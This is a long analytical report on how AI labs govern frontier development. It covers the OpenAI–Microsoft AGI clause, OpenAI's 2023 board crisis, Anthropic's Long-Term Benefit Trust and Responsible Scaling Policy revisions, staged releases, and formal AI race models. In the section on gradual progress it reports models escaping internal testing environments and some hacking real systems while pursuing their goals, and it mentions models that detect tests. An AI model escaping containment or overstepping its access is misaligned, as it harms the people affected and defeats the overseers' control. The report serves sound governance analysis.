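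Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but this test did not fully settle how to tell whether AGI had been reached. It required that the systems be able to generate the profit, and the companies could have argued for years over whether they were. At $10 billion a year, a company would need ten years to earn the full $100 billion. The test also moved the clause away from its original purpose, since it would count a sufficiently profitable office assistant as AGI but not a system that could design weapons and had no customers.

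The expert panel of October 2025 dealt with the conflict of interest. OpenAI would still have to declare AGI first, but it could no longer settle the matter alone. Even impartial panelists would have had a hard job, because they would have had to pick one point in a gradual progression and say that AGI began there. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged, but they gave up both two months later.

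OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement on April 27, 2026, one day after Altman published his principles. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied.

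Both companies got terms they could plan around. OpenAI could use other cloud providers immediately, without having to prove it had built AGI, and Microsoft gained payments that a declaration of AGI could not stop. A sum and a date are much easier to enforce than a judgment about AGI, but they also give Microsoft rights to whatever OpenAI builds before 2033, even systems so powerful that OpenAI had tried to exclude them from the 2019 deal.

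Just over four months after the amendment, Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the 2025 terms, the same statement from the company would have gone to the panel, and billions of dollars would have depended on the panel's decision.

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be able to stop the company at a critical moment, even if investors and executives wanted to go ahead. The board controlled the for-profit company, and most board members held no equity in it. The charter stated that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

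On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave no example and did not claim that OpenAI had built anything dangerous. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him, including Sutskever, lost their seats.

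The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not support its decision by pointing to an event that others could see. Sutskever later testified that he had spent a year gathering proof against Altman, but employees heard none of it that weekend, so they had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

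For that reason, the episode is only a partial test of whether such a board could stop a dangerous project. Directors who could show the staff a model behaving dangerously might have kept many of them on their side. But the employees also had a lot to lose, because the planned share sale depended on Altman's return. Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. If the directors had held firm, most of the staff could have moved to Microsoft within days and continued the same work there, outside the board's authority.

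The board had also asked employees and investors to bear the cost. Its directors held no shares, which made them more independent but left them with nothing to offer those who did. A board that expects to stop a lab at the last moment would need employees and investors to accept the possible loss long beforehand.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its governance without a trigger for AGI. It wrote an early version of the design into its investment documents in 2021, the year it was founded, and published the details in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The number of directors they elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised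 money, reaching a majority within four years.

Anthropic said it needed the Trust because of "the potential for extreme events". It expected the trustees to choose directors who would make sure that the company's leaders tested future models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else. It did not expect them to interfere with ordinary business. The trustees can choose directors at any time, so they never have to agree on whether AGI has arrived. That makes the Trust better suited to gradual progress than the Microsoft clause was. It might be too slow in a very fast takeoff, because the trustees act by choosing directors, who then have to direct the company's executives.

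*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes its limits. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They get advance notice of certain major actions and can ask for information, but the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and his co-authors called a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. The required majority rises over time because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as the stakes grew.

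Critics saw the failsafe as a serious weakness. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that the public did not know how large the majority had to be, so it could not tell how easily investors could overrule the trustees. More than two years later, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that the company's certificate of incorporation contained no way to override the Trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

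The same post described a more immediate problem, a vacancy on the board. In early October 2026, the trustees were entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of their four seats had been empty since May. The Trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and stockholders had chosen the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties. Until the trustees filled the seat, they lacked the majority Anthropic had promised them, and he could decide a tied vote against their three directors.

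The trustees have also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff. By October 2026 only one of them remained, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization. The others were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. The four trustees are accomplished and have no evident reason to favor investors, but none has made a career of studying how AI systems fail. Cuéllar's move also raises the question of how independent trustees are if they may later work for the company.

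Anthropic changed the balance again when it prepared to go public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, preserves the Trust's power to elect a majority of the board. It also creates a single new share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders, with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders' share expires once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiration date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Based on the figures he reports, the founders own about a tenth of Anthropic, and they have pledged to give away 80 percent of that, which will not reduce their votes.

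Investors who buy the stock accept in advance that caution may reduce their returns. The filing warns them that they generally cannot affect the result of any vote, so they will have little power to punish the company for delaying a profitable model. OpenAI's directors had no such protection from investors in 2023. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay and can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. If he is right about the votes, the founders can use a failsafe against the trustees that Anthropic designed to protect investors.

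Anthropic has planned for the founders' departure too. Once their share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the Trust's stock passes to somebody who doesn't share the mission, directors must still follow the provisions on public benefit. But experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

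The Trust would be tested if the directors chosen by its trustees wanted to hold back a model that the founders wanted to release. Anthropic's conditions for delaying development are in a separate policy, so the trustees would have to rely on those directors to apply it. The trustees would also need the company's researchers to tell them about the model's dangers, and enough staff to stay if the directors blocked the release.

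## Safety policy: one critical moment or many steps

People who can hold back a model, such as Anthropic's directors, still have to judge when doing so makes anyone safer. That judgment depends a good deal on how they expect takeoff to go.

Someone who expects a single critical moment expects to learn little from today's products, because the system that matters will be very different. On this view, releasing products mainly attracts money, talent and competitors, which bring the moment closer, so caution means holding back and preparing for a system that doesn't exist yet. If progress comes in many small steps instead, each release can be practice for the next. Users find faults that the lab's testers missed, the lab corrects them while the damage is still small, and governments have time to write rules. A lab that keeps its models to itself loses this practice, and everyone else is surprised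 when they learn what it has built.

OpenAI publicly changed its view from one critical moment to many steps. Anthropic never planned around one moment, but in 2023 it promised to stop at certain points if its safeguards weren't ready. It promised to do so regardless of what its competitors did, but withdrew that commitment in 2026.

### GPT-2 and the reasons for caution

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it first published a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young researchers had trained and published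 their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Six years later, in March 2025, OpenAI attributed this caution to a belief it had given up. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment", when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do", and a lab should treat its current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example.

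Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI in 2024, objected on social media that this rewrote history. OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned at each step, the approach it now recommends. He said none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Nobody knew in advance that GPT-2 would turn out to be fairly harmless. He worried that OpenAI was now putting the burden of proof on people who wanted caution, so that a lab would keep releasing models until somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

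Brundage is mostly right about the history. Spam and fake news are a problem however AGI arrives, and the staged release looks much more like a gradual policy than a refusal to publish. In OpenAI's favor, it called the decision an experiment in 2019, partly because it thought researchers would eventually need rules for publishing more dangerous work. It was therefore practicing for later systems, but such practice makes sense on either view of takeoff.

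The dispute over why OpenAI was careful with GPT-2 affects how careful it should be with later models. If its only reason was a mistaken theory of AGI, it can drop the caution. But if it was careful because it didn't know what a new model would do, the same reason applies to every model since.

### Starting early to avoid a jump

OpenAI had also held its gradual view for longer than the 2025 statement suggests. Altman's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI wanted to release less powerful systems first so that there would be fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

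Altman wrote that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the dangers of releasing models, such as helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. He thought the most advanced labs might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He also expected the last stages of the transition to happen "pretty quickly", even if it started slowly, so his gradual view still included a critical period at the end.

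Altman also argued in the essay for building AGI soon. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff, partly because an early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", which is existing computing power that AI developers don't yet know how to use well.

Suppose the largest available computer doubles in power every year. If researchers discover how to build AGI when that computer can only just run it, they start with one copy and must wait for better hardware to do much more. If they make the same discovery five years later, they can run 32 copies on the first day, or perhaps one much larger system. The extra computing power makes a sudden jump in capability possible. If researchers develop AI early, they use new hardware as it appears, so capability rises in smaller steps.

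This argument depends on hardware improving at its own pace whatever the labs do. Critics pointed out that OpenAI soon sought far more hardware. In February 2024, newspapers reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand global chip production, and in January 2025 he helped announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers. If early development is safer because little hardware exists, a lab that pays for an enormous amount of new hardware removes that advantage.

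OpenAI could answer that computers already in use are not an overhang, since a lab that trains the largest model it can on each new machine has nothing left over. This is only partly convincing, because a lab also uses its computers to serve customers, and it could switch many of them to research within days if a model became good enough to do research by itself. A discovery that made AI ten times as efficient would also make every existing chip ten times as useful for that research, so the more chips there are, the larger the resulting jump. The argument from unused computing power is a reasonable case for starting early with hardware the world was going to build anyway, but a poor case for building much more.

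### Gradual progress can still be too fast

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI concluded that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". A writer at MIRI replied that continuous progress can still be fast enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Hanson in 2008.

Gradual progress can still be too fast for a lab to apply what it learns from one model to the next. Suppose users and researchers need six months to find a model's serious faults and learn how to prevent them. With yearly releases, the lab can apply those lessons to the next generation, but with monthly releases, six more generations will have followed before it has finished learning from the first. Each may be only slightly more capable than the last, so that capability rises smoothly, but the lab would always be relying on lessons from a much weaker system.

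Some faults may also appear only in stronger systems. For example, researchers get little practice at handling a model that can detect tests by working with models that can't. OpenAI partly conceded this when it wrote that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems". It also said that it might one day restrict a model to trusted users, or keep a model private and release something it had developed.

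A lab also cannot use a release to learn about harm that the model does beforehand. In the summer of 2026, researchers found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had escaped from internal testing environments, and that some had hacked into real systems while pursuing the goals they had been given (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Moving carefully from a small release to a large one would not have prevented these incidents.

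OpenAI has since extended its caution to earlier stages of development. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it asked whether the whole field should slow down as it nears systems that can improve themselves. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that safeguards would now guide the pace of development. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's next model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy. The next month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring labs to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It modeled the idea on aviation and nuclear power, but admitted that AI developers could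 not yet meet those industries' standards.

Altman and Brockman followed in November with their proposal to limit superintelligence, *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI now wants checks during training, as someone who expected one discontinuous moment would have wanted in 2019. None of this means that OpenAI has returned to expecting such a moment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

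Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, when most language models were still chatbots. To prepare for dangers that didn't exist yet but might emerge quickly, it wrote "if-then" rules. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

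The policy assumed gradual progress but treated each threshold as a small critical moment. It could work only if Anthropic could tell when a model had crossed a threshold and was willing to stop even if nobody else did.

Anthropic relaxed several details of its policy over the next two years. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after completing one three days late. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the best ones kept changing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it removed the requirement that ASL-3 security protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, exempting all of them, and it activated that standard the same month. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this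 level came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still includes the company's main promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

### The conditions for delay since 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that commitment in its original form. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

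Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such trials finish. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards it might eventually need. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

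Anthropic's other reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The conditions in the new rule are more specific than the summary people often give, that Anthropic promises to delay if it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) put the conditions in an appendix on competitors. The table gives them as they stand in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

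| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence that all competitors" who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay as needed until it does |
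| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that it could copy it at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor that is careless, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that situation, which is the one that people who worry about a race fear most. The second row is also hard to satisfy, because it requires evidence about every competitor with such a model, and a single secretive lab could make that evidence impossible to get.

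Suppose Anthropic needs six months to make a model safe and is two months ahead of its nearest rival. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to pause for all six months. Under the current policy, it would have to pause for about two months, until its lead was gone, and could then continue with the safety work unfinished. If it had no lead, the first row would not require any delay.

Version 3.1 of the policy made explicit that Anthropic can still pause whenever it wants, and in the current version Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix doesn't require it. Anthropic also added a requirement that both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve any report that justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other labs' systems already pose. This is a real constraint, but the board and the trust can approve such a report, whereas the old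 policy required Anthropic to stop.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, defended the change in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but argued that it had never really bound itself, because it could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. His account of the wording is fair, and it means the 2023 promise was weaker than many people thought. The current promises are also harder to rely on, because Anthropic can revise them in the same way.

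### A threshold crossed on paper

Both promises of delay in the appendix apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which is roughly what Bostrom called crossover. The definition has been difficult to get right, and Anthropic revised it in April and July.

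Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the speed, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, a very small difference on which to base a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold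 already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

Zinner reports that on November 10, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, which it did not identify. One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the amendment concerned the company's whole research program. Zinner found no separate announcement. If this was the beginning of takeoff, informed people had disagreed for weeks about whether it had happened before Anthropic disclosed it.

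Twenty days later, Amodei announced a delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Johnson instead describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. He also quotes Amodei on recent decisions to pause some releases and limit how employees used a new model, so Anthropic seems to have taken several separate measures.

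Delaying a model's release protects the public from misuse, but the lab can still use the model to build its successor. Delaying training slows the development of successors, so it would help much more if the main danger is AI that improves AI.

Amodei called the decision proactive and did not attribute it to any incident. The appendix probably did not require it, because that would have taken clear evidence that no competitor was close. This is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will sometimes stop without a rule forcing it to, but it is modest evidence. Six weeks is a short time, and investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

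### Correction or loosened caution?

Amodei still rejects a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he says the field must slow down for "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He also admits that a race to the top works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

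Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this leads other labs to join both races. This goes somewhat further than Amodei admitted. But Mowshowitz also notes that, by Amodei's account, the strategy works to some extent from second place, so Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence. He had earlier concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research.

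OpenAI was right to stop expecting a sudden jump. AI arrived as a series of increasingly useful systems, and people learned things from using them that they could not have worked out in advance. But OpenAI went too far in concluding that releasing systems generally helps safety. Whether it helps depends on how fast the systems improve and whether the danger begins only after release. OpenAI's new checks on training suggest that it has partly recognized these limits.

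Anthropic's case is different because its two main reasons for changing the policy explain different changes. It learned that progress has no clear thresholds, which is a good reason to rewrite rules that depended on them. But only its other reason, competition, explains why it withdrew its promise to stop even if other labs didn't. A lab that can't tell whether it has crossed a line can act as if it has, and Anthropic says it did this when it applied stricter safeguards to models it was unsure about.

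The argument from competition also relies partly on the idea of a decisive moment. If the first lab to succeed determines the outcome, a careful lab that pauses alone may let a careless one succeed first. If many labs' systems will matter, a lone pause removes one source of danger, and the main drawback is that the careful lab loses influence. Anthropic's public strategy assumes a world of many labs, but its reason for not pausing alone is strongest if the first lab to succeed determines the outcome.

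Another weakness of the gradual view as a guide to safety is that it gives labs no point at which to stop. Each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last, which did no great harm. But if each of twenty models carried an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18 percent. People who believed in a decisive moment at least expected that caution would eventually have to override everything else, even if their belief misled them about what that moment would look like.

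Amodei now wants the law to set the stopping points. He proposes making a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Johnson reports that Amodei also favors pausing training until the corresponding safeguards exist, with a federal center deciding when a pause is warranted. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, but it would apply to every American lab at once. Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

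## What race models predict and how large the leads are

Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead, so the size of the lead determines how much safety work the promise makes possible. In formal models of technology races, a leader can likewise give up some of its lead to be more careful. Expecting a decisive moment can make competitors in these models hurry if losing seems unbearable, or take more care if an accident seems unbearable.

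### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report published as a journal article in 2016, gives a simple and influential model in which several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

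A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's skills, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D, the leader's safety is:

s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1

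D uses the same units as safety. If full precautions would take ten months, for example, a two-month lead gives D = 0.2. With e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

The teams reach this result by undercutting each other. If the leader took every precaution, the runner-up could overtake it by lowering its safety to just under 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 on average to the runner-up, while letting the leader succeed would be worth only 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to stay ahead, the runner-up cuts further, and so on until the leader reaches 0.4. The runner-up would then have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, which is worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to cut further.

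### Two effects of expecting a decisive moment

The belief that the winner takes everything raises e, because each team expects to have little left if it loses. If e rises from 0.5 to 1 in the example, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

Fear of catastrophe should have the opposite effect, but the 2013 model cannot show this because it fixes the value of a disaster at 0. The following extension is not in the paper. Let a disaster be worth −L, where a larger L means a greater fear of disaster. The runner-up stops undercutting when overtaking and losing are equally good:

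(s − D) − L(1 − s + D) = s(1 − e) − L(1 − s)

Solving for s gives s = D(1 + L)/e, again with a maximum of 1. The table keeps D at 0.2.

| How the teams see the race | e | L | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Losing is twice as bad | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A disaster is as bad as success is good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both changes together | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
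| A rival's success is as bad as a disaster | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

When both changes happen together, they cancel out exactly. In the last row, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, so e = 1 + L. The leader's safety is then D, and fearing a worse disaster doesn't raise it. Musk's fear that DeepMind would create one mind to rule the world came close to this view.

In this formula, e and L describe the runner-up, because the runner-up's willingness to overtake determines how careful the leader can be without losing its lead. The leader's fear of catastrophe does not make it safer if the runner-up isn't afraid.

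### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's skill is random. The table applies their formulas to teams with e = 1 and skills spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the largest possible difference in skill matters twice as much as giving up every precaution.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
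| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. If skills range up to 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

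Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' skills increases the risk. A team that knows nothing about skills can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but a team that knows it is just behind can see that it would. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

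### Races that depend partly on luck

In the 2013 model, the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with a probability. If one of two states has a score k higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a lead wins it. With k = 0.2, the state ahead wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 88 percent if m is 10, and almost always if m is 50. Decisiveness does not measure how much the winner gains, which e partly captures.

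Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. They also qualified the earlier result about information, finding that knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race safer than knowing only one's own, unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, this reverses at about m = 6.

One of their historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles, and it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Musk's rule of overestimating competitors makes the same mistake more likely.

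Luck also changes what happens between teams that are exactly level. Under the 2013 formula they choose no safety because D is 0, and fear of disaster doesn't help because it only multiplies D. Solving the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues for two level states instead gives a safety of 2/(me), capped at 1. With e = 0.5, that is 0.4 when m is 10 and 0.1 when m is 40. Including the harm from disaster, as before, gives 2(1 + L)/(me). Level competitors can therefore be somewhat cautious if luck plays a large part, and they are more careful when they fear disaster more.

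In another version of their model, the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, as it would if both states tested dangerous systems during the race. Both states are then less careful, because a state's precautions slow only itself while its rival shares the benefit.

A large lead may also be less safe than D/e implies, if the team behind becomes desperate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. The people running AI labs have far more at stake than the participants did, but the result is a reason to doubt that a team that is hopelessly behind will calmly give up.

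### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who favor racing often describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this description is wrong for superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals have good reason to attack the leading state's data centers before it finishes. Losing control of the system would be catastrophic, since it could defeat any army. And the few people who controlled it could overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one.

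Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is so dangerous that each state would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, a situation they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing whatever its rival does.

These payoffs also show how much a state must trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why people who agree that racing is dangerous can still disagree about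 whether to race.

Even a rational state may accept a large risk if it doesn't trust its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, as in the last row of the earlier table, it will go ahead. But the 20 percent is not fixed, because an American project gives China a reason to start its own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this one of its main objections to racing.

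### How well the models fit the labs

The central assumption of the race models, that safety work slows development, fits the labs fairly well. Testing takes time, and Amodei gave competition as a reason not to pause alone. But some safety research also makes products better, as training from human feedback did, so safety work does not always slow a lab by the full time it takes.

The assumption of a single winner fits AI labs much less well. Several companies sell AI models of similar ability, and a weaker lab's system can also do harm. The version of the race model in which the loser's safety also counts is closer to this situation, and it is more pessimistic. Race models also assume that competitors choose a level of safety once, whereas labs choose again with every AI model, can watch how others respond, and may eventually have to obey a law.

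Armstrong and colleagues also take the number of teams as given, but the fear that someone else would win was a reason for founding OpenAI. In the models, an additional team usually increases the risk, even if the level of enmity between teams stays the same.

The 2013 formula predicts almost no precautions when the lead is tiny. But in November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks despite having close competitors. The labs must therefore have reasons for caution that the formula omits, or think that a few weeks are unlikely to decide who wins. The models are more useful for showing which changes make a race more dangerous than for estimating the chance of disaster.

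### Leads in 2026

By public measures, the leading labs are very close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly lower, tying with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. Google was therefore less than two months behind Anthropic in reaching that score.

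Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months further back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the release date of each major open-weight model to that of the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
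| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

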